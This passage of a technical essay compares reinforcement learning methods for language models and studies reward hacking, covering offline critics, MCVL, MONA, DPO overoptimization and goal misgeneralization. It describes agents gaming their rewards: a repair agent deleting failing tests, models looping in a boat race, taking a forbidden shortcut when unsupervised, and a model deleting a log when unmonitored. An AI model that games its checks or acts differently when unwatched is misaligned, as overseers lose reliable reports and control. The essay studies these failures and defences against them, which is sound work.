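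The reply was that Q, the advantage and δ are estimates of how an action affects the sum of future rewards, not rewards themselves. Methods built on them therefore maximize that sum more consistently than REINFORCE does, and researchers will probably find even better ones. Suppose the repair agent opens a file and the critic's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The step earns no reward, but with γ = 1 its δ is 0.3, so training reinforces it immediately.

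A critic does make training more effective, but it doesn't give the network a new target. With fresh data and an exact critic, all four multipliers produce the same update on average, and the better ones only reduce the noise. A critic changes the average direction of training only when its estimates are wrong.

The argument applies less well to Q-learning. There, the temporal-difference error multiplies ∇Q instead of ∇ log π, so training adjusts a prediction of future reward, and the network has to represent something about reward. The argument also doesn't show that a policy gradient can't produce a network that pursues reward. Another participant warned against assuming that an update can never lead to planning because it only makes some actions more likely, which would be like assuming that next-word prediction can only produce mimicry.

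### Probabilities that encode values

With a KL penalty, the gap between predicting reward and choosing actions narrows. In each state, the best policy maximizes

Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy and Q(s, a) is the return to expect after action a, minus any later KL penalties, if the policy acts optimally from then on. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, find the best policy by rewriting this expression. Define

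V(s) = β log Σₐ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π\*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

Subtracting V(s) makes the probabilities in π\* sum to one. Taking logarithms of the second line gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) + β log [π\*(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

Putting this in place of Q in the original expression turns it into

V(s) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*, and V(s) is the highest score any policy can get.

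Suppose the repair agent's next token is either "open", which leads to the configuration file, or "edit", which starts a random change. With β = 0.3, the formulas give V = 0.347 and these probabilities:

| Token | π₀ | Q | π\* | β log(π\*/π₀) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| open | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.353 |
| edit | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.247 |

The last column differs from Q by 0.347 in both rows. Someone with only the two sets of probabilities could work out that "open" is worth 0.6 more than "edit", but not how promising the situation was, because adding 0.2 to both Q-values would raise V by 0.2 and leave the probabilities unchanged.

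For a single answer with one reward at the end and no discounting, one extra number per prompt, the prompt's value, fills this gap. Each token determines the next state, so the value of the new state equals the Q-value of the token just chosen. Adding β log(π\*/π₀) for each token so far to the prompt's value therefore gives the value at any point in the answer. *From r to Q* (2024) proves a related result for text generation. With the reference policy fixed, each reward function has its own optimal Q-function, from which the reward can be recovered.

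The running sum of log-probabilities stops tracking value when an agent uses tools. If the repair agent runs the tests and they fail, the value of its situation drops, but its log-probabilities don't reflect the drop because the model didn't generate the test output. An agent would therefore need a new value estimate after each tool response.

### Q-learning as a policy gradient

*Soft Q-learning* replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with the V defined above. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) notes that ordinary Q-learning is the limit as β goes to zero. In the two-token example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.01 raises V from 0.347 to 0.684, close to the maximum of 0.7.

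Schulman and colleagues proved that a soft Q-learning update is also a policy gradient update. The simplest case is a task with one action and one reward. Training reduces the squared error ½(Q − r)², and writing Q as V + β log(π/π₀) gives the gradient

(Q − r) · (β ∇ log π + ∇V)

Training moves the weights against this gradient. If the reward is higher than Q, the first term makes the action more likely. Averaged over actions from the current policy, this term equals β times the policy gradient for reward minus the KL penalty, with V as the baseline. The second term fits V to the penalized reward. The gradient splits into the same two terms for tasks with many steps.

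To test this, the researchers replaced the update in A2C, an on-policy actor–critic method, with the Q-learning update and left the rest of the system unchanged. The theory implied a weight of 100 on fitting the values, but that weight made both methods unstable. With A2C's usual weight of 0.5, the two methods' learning curves were almost identical on most of the Atari games they tried.

The result may also help explain why Q-learning often works even though its value estimates are very inaccurate. If its updates also act as policy gradients, they can improve the policy without good forecasts of reward. That gives us less reason to think that a Q-learning agent acts on accurate predictions of reward.

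Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, brought the idea to language models. Their method, KLQ, calculates Q from the model's log-probabilities and a small added value head, then trains Q towards a mixture of recorded rewards and later value estimates. It has no separate policy loss, because changing Q changes the probabilities. They proved that if each round of training fits its targets exactly, KLQ produces the same sequence of policies as a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty on distance from the previous policy, measured in the opposite direction from the usual penalty.

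KLQ and ordinary PPO earned similar rewards when used to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and to reply helpfully and harmlessly in conversation. Both also moved the model a similar distance from the original, but a language model acting as judge preferred KLQ's answers at every strength of the penalty for moving away from the original. Methods that earn similar rewards can therefore produce different answers, though the size of the difference is uncertain because each comparison used only 32 prompts.

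KLQ is on-policy, so its results are evidence about changing the learning rule while still training on fresh data. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ could also learn from expert demonstrations or old answers, but they didn't test this.

### Values without a separate critic

*Soft Policy Optimization*, from Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Meta, learns from old answers and other systems' data. It estimates the prompt's value by sampling 800 answers from the original model, then calculates the later values with the running sum. These values are always consistent with one another, so bootstrapping between tokens would correct nothing. Training only needs to make the last value match the reward. The same cancellation removed the values of partial answers from ReVal's loss.

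The researchers used Soft Policy Optimization to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming contests and compared the method with PPO, using the same reward and β. In one version, half the training data came from a fixed collection of correct solutions by people, a larger Llama model and earlier training runs. PPO solved more problems on a single attempt (8.4% against 6.3%), but Soft Policy Optimization solved more with ten attempts, because PPO had quickly settled on one solution per problem.

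At their shared optimum, both methods would keep the correct solutions in their original proportions, so PPO's narrowing means it hadn't reached that optimum. The learning rule may explain the difference, but the methods also used different data and sampled their answers differently. Still, two methods with the same objective produced different policies, even after 100,000 training steps.

*VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different implied value, the ordinary expected return without the KL penalty subtracted. In the two-token example this is 0.489, and the penalty is 0.142. A token's advantage is β log(π/π₀) minus the penalty, so "open" gets 0.353 − 0.142 = 0.211, which equals its Q-value minus 0.489. One part of VIMPO's loss makes these advantages add up to the answer's reward minus the group average. Another part uses them in a PPO-style update, so different tokens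 can receive different credit without a critic.

On a 4-billion-parameter model, VIMPO averaged 39.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 37.4% for GRPO. The researchers also flipped a quarter of the training rewards at random, marking some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. After 200 steps, VIMPO scored 35.9% and GRPO 32.2%. They suggest that VIMPO was less sensitive because its policy update doesn't scale directly with each reward.

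If that explanation is correct, the learning rule affects how much damage a faulty grader does. The evidence is limited because each result comes from a single run and GRPO had no KL penalty. Random errors are also easier to average out than a consistent flaw that a model can learn to exploit.

### Where the equivalences stop

Someone making the case for little change can confuse a policy that training has optimized for reward with one that is optimal for it, a mistake that one participant in the debate over Turner's post thought Bostrom had made. The broadest result supporting the case describes the optimal policy, and real training stops well short of that. The equivalence between updates applies earlier in training, but only if the actions come from the current policy. Brown and colleagues point out that Schulman's version requires new samples after every update.

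The equivalence fails when data is limited, as in the earlier log of two repair sessions. Q-learning and a policy gradient would both find the route from the complaint to the right change if they had unlimited new attempts, but with only the log, Q-learning finds it and averaging recorded returns does not. Data from other systems causes a related problem. Cao and colleagues guarantee that training gets close to the best policy only if the data covers the alternatives.

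The learning rule can matter even with fresh data. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. When only a complete, valid path earned a reward, a policy gradient reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, while Q-learning's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The Q-learning model's values depended almost entirely on its current position and destination, so they didn't reflect whether it had made an illegal jump earlier. The values of good and bad intermediate moves converged to the same number.

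Q-learning worked only after the researchers also penalized each illegal jump. It then did about as well on paths from an older copy of the model as on fresh ones, and it scored higher than the policy gradient on new problems. It also kept many correct paths per problem, while the policy gradient without a KL penalty ended up with one. The model was tiny and its Q-learning had no KL penalty, so Q-learning may not fail in the same way on larger models. If it does, a developer who switched to it would have to start rewarding individual steps, and someone would have to decide which steps were good, so changing the learning rule would also mean changing the reward.

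Approximation error matters too, because two ways of calculating the same value can generalize differently. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model trained from the same language models, with the same data and loss. One used a separate output to score each answer, and the other used the log-probability ratio β log(π/π₀). Across six models, the log-probability version usually did worse on paraphrased or translated answers, though it did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. It relied more on an answer's exact words, so raising the score of one answer could leave an equivalent answer's score unchanged or even lower it.

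These were reward models for complete answers, but critics could differ in the same way. A separate critic might treat two differently worded sessions as similar because they had reached the same fault, while an implied value might treat them as unrelated. The separate critic would then be better at combining old records, including those that together showed a way to cheat.

A model can also score almost as well as the best policy while behaving very differently from it in some situations. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that the shortfall in score is exactly β times the sum of KL(π ‖ π\*) over the states in an episode, averaged over the episodes the model itself produces, so rare states have little effect on the score. Suppose a situation arises once in 10,000 episodes, and the model always takes an action there that the best policy would take 0.7% of the time. The divergence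 in that state is about 5, so with β = 0.05 the mistake lowers the average score by only 0.000025.

An unmonitored chance to delete a log could be such a situation. Fresh samples would rarely include it, and a fixed dataset might not include it at all, so a developer comparing scores couldn't tell whether a model would take the chance. The model's behaviour there would depend on how its training method generalized from other situations, which the equivalences don't determine.

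## Reward hacking when learning from recorded data

An agent that repairs programs could learn to delete failing tests in three ways. It might delete one by chance during training, receive a reward and repeat the behavior. It might learn from a log in which someone else deleted tests and was rewarded. Or its critic might assign a high value to deleting tests even though nobody in the log did so. The third could happen even if the grader had no flaws, because the agent is exploiting an error in its own critic.

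| Training method | Finds a flaw in the reward by trial | Learns a flaw already in the data | Exploits its own critic's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO on fresh answers | Yes | No | No critic |
| PPO on fresh answers | Yes | No | Briefly, until new attempts correct the critic |
| Q-learning with a growing replay buffer | Yes | Yes, if the buffer holds others' data | Until it tries the overrated action |
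| Offline Q-learning without pessimism | No | Yes | Yes, with nothing to correct it |
| Offline Q-learning with strong pessimism | No | Yes | Less often |
| Imitation of successful records | No | Yes | No critic |
| DPO | No | Yes | No critic, but its implied reward can be wrong in the same way |

The pretraining data for any of these models may include text about rigged tests. The middle column covers only cheats that the reinforcement learning data marks as successes.

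### How a critic comes to overrate actions

Q-learning's target uses the critic's highest estimate across actions, which produces overestimates even when the critic's errors average zero. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, all with a true value of zero, and the critic's estimate of each is off by an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that all ten estimates fall below x is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a given estimate does. The expected value of the highest estimate is therefore about 1.5. With a hundred actions, it is about 2.5. Researchers call this overestimation *maximization bias*.

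If we add a sound action worth 1, and the critic estimates its value exactly, at least one of ten worthless actions will still get a higher estimate 82% of the time. With a hundred worthless actions, it is practically certain that at least one will.

An offline learner never tries the actions it overrates, so nothing corrects its estimates of their value. The highest estimates also tend to be for the actions that the data covers worst, since those estimates have the largest errors.

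One remedy, double Q-learning, uses one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value. If the two networks' errors were independent, the second network's estimate for the chosen action would average zero in the example. TD3, a popular method for controlling robots, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. But two networks that learn from the same log tend to make the same mistakes. If both rate deleting tests highly because other deletions in the log did no harm, neither remedy helps.

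Pessimism deals with shared mistakes more directly. If the training method subtracts 2 from the estimate of every uncovered action, the chance that some worthless action is rated above the sound one falls to about 1.3% with ten rivals and 13% with a hundred. The learner needs more pessimism as the number of options grows, and a language model has an enormous number of possible commands. Restricting the critic to a few proposals from an imitation policy, as SHARSA does, also limits the problem, but the expected highest error among 32 proposals is still about 2.1.

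Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, recorded a closely related failure. They trained a reward model on random movements of a simulated four-legged robot, then froze the model while the robot's policy and critic kept learning from its predictions. In one of ten runs, the policy pushed the predicted return far above what the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. The errors were in a reward model rather than a critic, but in both cases training steered the policy toward behavior that a learned model overestimated.

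### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

Pessimism can also protect against a faulty reward, sometimes surprisingly well. Li and colleagues took standard datasets of robot movements and either set every reward to zero, drew each reward at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward. They then trained about 16,000 agents on the altered data, using five offline methods.

The table gives scores for one of the more pessimistic methods, an actor–critic called ATAC, on three simulated robots that are rewarded for moving forward quickly. A score of 0 matches random movement and 100 matches an expert. "Medium" data comes from a half-trained policy, "replay" data from everything an agent recorded while training to that level, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of half-trained and expert policies.

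| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, replay | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Walker, medium | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Walker, replay | 19 | 86 | 67 | 67 | 42 |
| Cheetah, medium | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

On the medium Hopper data, training on any of the three wrong rewards produced a better policy than training on the true one. The true reward favors staying upright and moving forward, so the reversed reward penalizes both. The policy trained on the reversed reward still kept Hopper upright for an average of 998 steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 457 for the policy that had collected the data.

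The explanation has two parts. First, ATAC's pessimism can lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions to twice the worst return that any sequence of the recorded rewards could produce. Falling over takes the robot outside its data, so ATAC rates falling as worse than staying upright, even if the robot is penalized at every step for staying upright. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. Second, the recording stopped whenever the robot fell, so the longest recordings were also the best ones. To stay within such data for a long time, a robot has to move well.

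They illustrate this with a small grid containing a key and some lava. In the recorded data, an episode ended early if the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there. A pessimistic learner reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards, whereas a policy that imitated the data failed.

#### Where the effect weakened or vanished

Cheetah cannot fall, and all its records are 1,000 steps long. With no link between length and quality, training with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. It did much worse than imitation on the medium-expert data, because the robot could run either well or badly and still stay within its data. On the replay data, ATAC with wrong rewards still beat imitation, but it scored about a fifth to a half lower than with the true reward. Replay data is more varied, so it contains more ways of surviving without doing the task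 well.

Some methods did badly even on favourable data. CQL, which lowers the values of actions outside the data, scored 81 on the medium Walker data with the true reward and between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones. The wrong rewards were probably not the main cause of these low scores. The researchers had removed the moments of falling from the data used with wrong rewards, and CQL scored only 2 with the true reward when they removed those moments there too.

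Removing the falls matters for ATAC too, because if they had stayed in the data, the robot could have fallen over and still stayed within the data. The researchers also tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward using the true scores, then ran the chosen setting with new random seeds. A developer who didn't know that the reward was wrong would have no true scores to check.

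In 15 robot-arm tasks, training with wrong rewards generally worked at least as well as imitation. When the arm had to reach a target, ATAC succeeded in 81% to 83% of attempts with wrong rewards, compared with 86% with the true reward and 59% for imitation. The researchers had marked each success as a final state where the arm could stay forever. Without those marks, the data would generally have lost its helpful bias.

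They also tested whether removing every unsafe step from a dataset was enough to produce a safe agent. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine of 16 datasets, and the best specialized method for each dataset did so on seven. On the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's safety costs were about three to six times the limit.

#### What the theorem requires

Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much a wrong reward can cost. If π\* is the best policy under the true reward and π̂ is the policy learned from the wrong one, then with high probability

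V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι)

where both returns use the true reward and ι shrinks as the learner gets more data and more pessimism. The (discounted) chance that the learned policy leaves the data is at most ι.

The theorem requires that the wrong rewards lie between −1 and 1, that some policy can stay within the data, and that allowing a policy to leave the data slightly does not permit a large gain in the wrong reward. The analysis also assumes that the data covers what the best policy would do.

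The most demanding condition concerns the bias of the data. Every policy that stays within the data and scores nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward must also come within about ε of the best true return. The condition holds if an optimal policy collected all the data, because the only way to stay within the data is then to behave optimally. It also holds if someone stopped the recording whenever things started to go wrong.

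For the repair agent, the condition would mean that no cheat in the log could earn a top score. A single rewarded session in which tests were deleted might violate it. Li and colleagues warn that if the data is biased against the behaviour its user wants, even a correct reward may not produce that behaviour. They add that offline learning can pick up social biases from its data, and that these are hard to remove by changing the rewards.

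#### A learner that later explores

This protection depends on actions being absent from the data, so it may not last once the agent starts adding new attempts. In the earlier example, pessimism cut the estimated value of deleting the tests from 0.9 to 0.4. Suppose the agent then starts working on live tasks and deletes the tests once, and the grader gives a reward of 1. The deletion is now in the data, so its estimated value rises towards 1 and the penalty for unfamiliarity shrinks. In Li and colleagues' grid example, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so it is half as large after four examples as after one.

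The replay results support the same conclusion. Of the datasets tested, the replay datasets most resemble the buffer of an agent that is still learning, and the reward mattered more when agents trained on them. Li and colleagues contrast offline learning with exploration, which needs a reward that is right everywhere the agent might go. A model trained offline could therefore behave well for a reason that no longer applies once it is allowed to explore.

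### Screening each new experience

A learner that explores needs a defence that works on new experience as it arrives. Opryshko and colleagues built one called Modification-Considering Value Learning, or MCVL. It draws on an old proposal in AI safety that an agent should judge any change to its values by the values it has now. MCVL wraps around an ordinary off-policy learner and controls what enters the replay buffer:

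1. The agent takes a step and receives a reward. If the reward is close to what a learned reward model predicted, the step goes straight into the buffer.
2. If not, the software makes two copies of the learner. One trains for a fixed number of updates on the existing buffer. The other trains for the same number with the new step added to every batch. The results are two forecasts of the agent's future policy, one with the new step and one without.
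3. The software freezes the current reward model R and value function Q and uses them to score both policies. Each policy runs from the same starting states for n steps, and its score is the average of R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQₙ.
4. If the policy that learned from the new step scores at least as well as the other, the step enters the buffer. Otherwise the software discards it and resets the environment.

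In a small task called Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives 5 points for a move that pushes the box down. When the agent first steps on the tile, the reward differs enough from the reward model's prediction to trigger a check. The copy of the policy that trains on this step learns to keep returning to the tile. The frozen evaluator doesn't predict a reward for the tile, so it gives that copy a lower score, and the step is not added to the buffer.

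The forecasts need many updates, 500 in Box Moving and 5,000 or more in the other grid tasks. Comparing the policy just before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, because the policy changes only once the critic rates the cheat higher, and by then the evaluator does too. Replacing the reward of a rejected step with a large penalty worked less well than discarding the step. The penalties built up in the buffer and kept the cheat from appearing in later forecasts, so the check could not detect it.

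#### The 2ε guarantee

If the evaluator scores each policy within ε of its true return under the intended reward, MCVL rejects any step whose inclusion would lower the forecast policy's true return by more than 2ε. For example, with ε = 0.1, suppose the forecast policy would earn 0.8 without the step and 0.5 with it. Its score is then at least 0.7 without the step and at most 0.6 with it, so MCVL rejects the step. If the policy would instead earn 0.65 with the step, the scores could be 0.70 without it and 0.75 with it, and MCVL might accept the step. By the same reasoning, MCVL never rejects a step whose inclusion would raise the true return by more than 2ε.

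The error ε depends on the accuracy of the two learned parts. If the reward model is wrong by at most ε_R and the value function by at most ε_Q, and the scoring runs use the true environment, then

ε ≤ ε_R (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q

The grid tasks use γ = 0.95 and n = 30, which makes this about 15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q. A reward model that is wrong by up to 0.05 could therefore add 0.79 to ε and 1.6 to the threshold. Opryshko and colleagues expect the error to be smaller in practice, because the same evaluator scores both policies and many of its mistakes cancel.

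The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. Each accepted step could slightly reduce the intended reward, and these losses could add up over a long series. The check also skips steps whose rewards match the prediction. Most importantly, the evaluator must estimate the intended reward accurately even for policies that cheat, and developers lack such an evaluator when a reward is faulty. MCVL tries to provide this accuracy through its starting data.

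#### Results on seven tasks

The researchers compared MCVL with ordinary off-policy learners and with an "oracle" that trained on the true reward. The ordinary learners exploited the flaws, while MCVL's final true performance was comparable to the oracle's on all seven tasks. The researchers also tested a simpler defence that froze the reward model after its initial training and added every new step to the buffer.

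| Task | Flaw in the reward | Did the frozen reward model alone match the oracle? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box Moving | A tile pays 5 points for pushing the box the wrong way | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when nobody is watching | No |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | No |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes worthless rocks pay 10 points | Yes |
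| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the arm in one small region pays 50 points | Yes |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hard impacts at speed inflate the reward | Yes |
| HalfCheetah | Running with the nose near the ground inflates the reward | Yes |

The simpler defence was enough on five tasks, so learning the reward before the agent encountered the flaw provided much of the protection. The forecasts made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, where the frozen reward model was inaccurate and nine of the ten runs using it did worse than the oracle's worst run. The comparison in Tomato Watering was unfair because only MCVL had a world model that the bucket could not corrupt.

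MCVL depended on that world model because it scores each policy by simulating what the policy would do. If the simulation showed watered tomatoes whenever the agent put the bucket on its head, the cheat would get an excellent score. The researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a simulator that determined whether the program worked without relying on the test report.

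MCVL also needs starting data without any hacking. For the grid tasks, the researchers collected this data in versions with the flaw removed. For the robots, random movement was enough because it almost never triggered the flaw. In Box Moving, 300 training steps on clean data prevented hacking in every run, but without those steps MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner. MCVL would also miss a cheat that the evaluator already rated highly. The CoastRunners boat is an example, because collecting points was a normal part of the game.

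Applying MCVL to a language model would take a lot of computation. On the robot tasks, it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training, even though it checked only surprising rewards. A language model would need two rounds of extra training for each check, plus a simulator for everything its commands might affect. Checking sessions in whole batches could reduce the computation, but nobody has tested that.

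### Preference training without new samples

DPO trains only on stored pairs of answers, so the model cannot find a flaw in the reward by trial and error. Training can still over-optimize an imperfect objective. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, cite work from 2024 that found this over-optimization in direct preference methods, which have no separate reward model.

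In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. As the models moved further from their starting point, the quality of their summaries rose and then fell, much as happens when a model trains against a learned reward. Some runs peaked after only a quarter of the data.

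The cause is visible in DPO's loss for a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂:

−log σ( β log [π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two terms matters. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.02. Training lowers the preferred answer to 0.01 and the rejected one to 0.001. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, so by this measure the model has improved. But the two answers have lost a combined probability of 0.029, and it has gone to answers that nobody compared.

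This resembles the errors an offline critic makes about actions missing from its data. The stored pairs don't show how good most answers are, and no new samples are collected to check what the model has started to say. The 2024 experiments involved single summaries, so they are only indirect evidence about agents on long tasks.

### What on-policy training does with a flaw

A language model can quickly find a flaw in its reward by trial and error. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 24,000 mathematics problems with a loophole planted in the prompts. The measured reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured by testing the model without the loophole, peaked at 0.51, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached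 zero after two. Training included a KL penalty, but with a coefficient of only 0.001.

Their remedy also starts from clean data. They briefly train the model on correct examples, find the main directions in which its weights move, and restrict later reinforcement learning to those directions. The best version still had a true reward of 0.53 after two passes. This preliminary study used one small model and one kind of loophole, so it provides little evidence about flaws a developer has not anticipated.

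Çağatan and Zhao ran language-model agents in the AI Safety Gridworlds, showing them each grid as text. They first tested existing models without training them. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track. The Qwen model also got a high safety score on the off-switch test, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

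These first tests are weak evidence of reward hacking because the prompts didn't describe the goal or the reward. When the researchers told another Qwen model to complete laps, its true score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of about 45.

In the more informative training experiments, Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before this training, the models scored near the minimum and showed no comparable gap between measured and true reward. In the boat race, the 7-billion and 14-billion models learned the back-and-forth trick, reaching a measured reward of about 22 and a true score near zero. In Absent Supervisor, both scores improved with model size, but a gap remained even at 14 billion parameters, where measured reward was about 40 and true performance about 25.

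Assigning credit to individual steps did not help, nor did giving the models a longer memory of past moves or prompting them to explore. A small bonus for varied output made no difference, and a larger one made the models incoherent. The researchers conclude that the models were competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, and then stopped exploring.

Recorded data might fix the boat race failure. In the version the models played, full laps would have earned a higher measured reward than stepping back and forth, about 50 compared with 22, but the models never tried one. A single recorded lap could have shown an off-policy learner the better strategy. Recorded data would not remove the cheat in Absent Supervisor, because the shortcut there earns more reward when nobody is watching. In the original tests, the off-policy agent Rainbow learned that shortcut too.

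### Short-horizon training and long-horizon values

Some cheats take several steps, and the early ones may look harmless. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a defence against such cheats called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA gives a step only its own immediate reward, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. Training therefore never reinforces a step because of its later results.

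Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward of 1 if it passes those tests. The overseer gives thorough tests a score of 0.7 and trivial ones 0.3. The program passes thorough tests half the time and trivial ones every time. With no discounting, the two choices compare as follows:

| First step | Overseer's approval | Expected later reward | Value in ordinary training | Value under MONA |
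| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough tests | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Trivial tests | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests even though it includes the overseer's approval.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a language model on a task like this one. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA largely avoided this. In a second task, a model summarized loan applications and then used its summaries to approve or reject them, and the final reward was biased against some applicants. Ordinary training encouraged the model to include sensitive information in its summaries, but MONA did not. In a third task, an agent on a grid could block a camera with one box and then push extra boxes into a hole for reward. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed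 in only the one box that its designers wanted.

This protection can work with off-policy data. If a developer sets γ to zero, Q-learning's target contains only the current step's reward and approval, and an overseer can score steps from an old log. But long-horizon value learning brings back the incentive that MONA removed. With γ at 1, the target for writing trivial tests is 0.3 plus the next state's value of 1, or 1.3. A bootstrapping critic could learn this value even from separate sessions, one with trivial tests and another in which a program passed similar tests.

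The longer backups that helped with long tasks do not restore the protection. A 50-step backup reduces how often one estimate feeds into another, but it still gives the first step credit for everything that follows, so the agent can remain just as responsive to distant rewards.

The overseer's approval could also reintroduce long-term rewards. Careful human approval is expensive, so a developer might replace it with a critic trained on final outcomes. That critic would have learned that trivial tests lead to high rewards, so it would approve of them. The protection remains only if the overseer judges the step itself and would object to trivial tests even when they lead to high rewards.

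An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a good plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Finding such plans is a large part of what a long-horizon critic is for, so the more reliably critics worked on long tasks, the more performance a developer would give up by using MONA.

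## Whether learned values make a model pursue goals

A critic that gives early steps credit for distant rewards trains a model to act in ways that lead to those rewards. But the trained model may not be pursuing those rewards. It could have learned habits that happen to score well, or another goal that coincided with a high score during training.

### Telling a goal from a habit

A system is goal-directed to the extent that it adapts its behaviour to reach the same outcome when circumstances change. Suppose a repair agent runs the tests after every edit. This could have several explanations, and changing the agent's circumstances would help tell them apart.

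| What the agent learned | Someone moves the tests to a new folder | One test demands a wrong answer | The grader now reads only the agent's summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habit of typing one command | Types the old command | Types the command | Types the command |
| Goal of passing tests | Finds the tests | Makes the program give the wrong answer | Keeps making the tests pass |
| Goal of a working program | Finds the tests | Reports the faulty test | Keeps repairing the program |
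| Goal of a high score | Finds the tests | Makes the program give the wrong answer | Neglects the program and polishes the summary |

Passing tests correlates with reward, so an agent that pursues passing tests behaves just like one that pursues a high score until the score no longer depends on the tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no extra instrumental reasoning, and that these two properties make several related goals plausible too.

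Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the distinction between goals and habits into a calculation. They compared two explanations of a path through a small grid. In the first, the system is an "agent" heading for some target square. In the second, it is a "device" whose fixed rule gives a probability for each move in each position, with no target. The path counts as goal-directed if

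Σ p(path | target) · η(target) > Σ p(path | rule) · η(rule)

where the sums run over all possible targets and rules, and η is the probability given to each beforehand.

They applied this to paths recorded after something in the grid had moved. In one, the system went competently to where the goal used to be, and the agent explanation made that path about eight million times as probable as the device explanation did. In another, the system got stuck after its starting point moved, and the device explanation fitted better. Neither path reached the goal, but only the first showed a system pursuing the wrong goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, so researchers usually change the circumstances and watch how the system behaves.

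### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. During training, the coin that gave the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. The failure became much rarer when they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them throughout the level.

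In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though keys were useful only for opening chests.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a version of this game in which most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests distinguish the two goals, but most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely do. A dataset of only the second kind would contain little evidence favoring chests over keys, whatever the learning rule. Replaying a few distinguishing levels many times might help an off-policy learner, but someone would have to collect them first.

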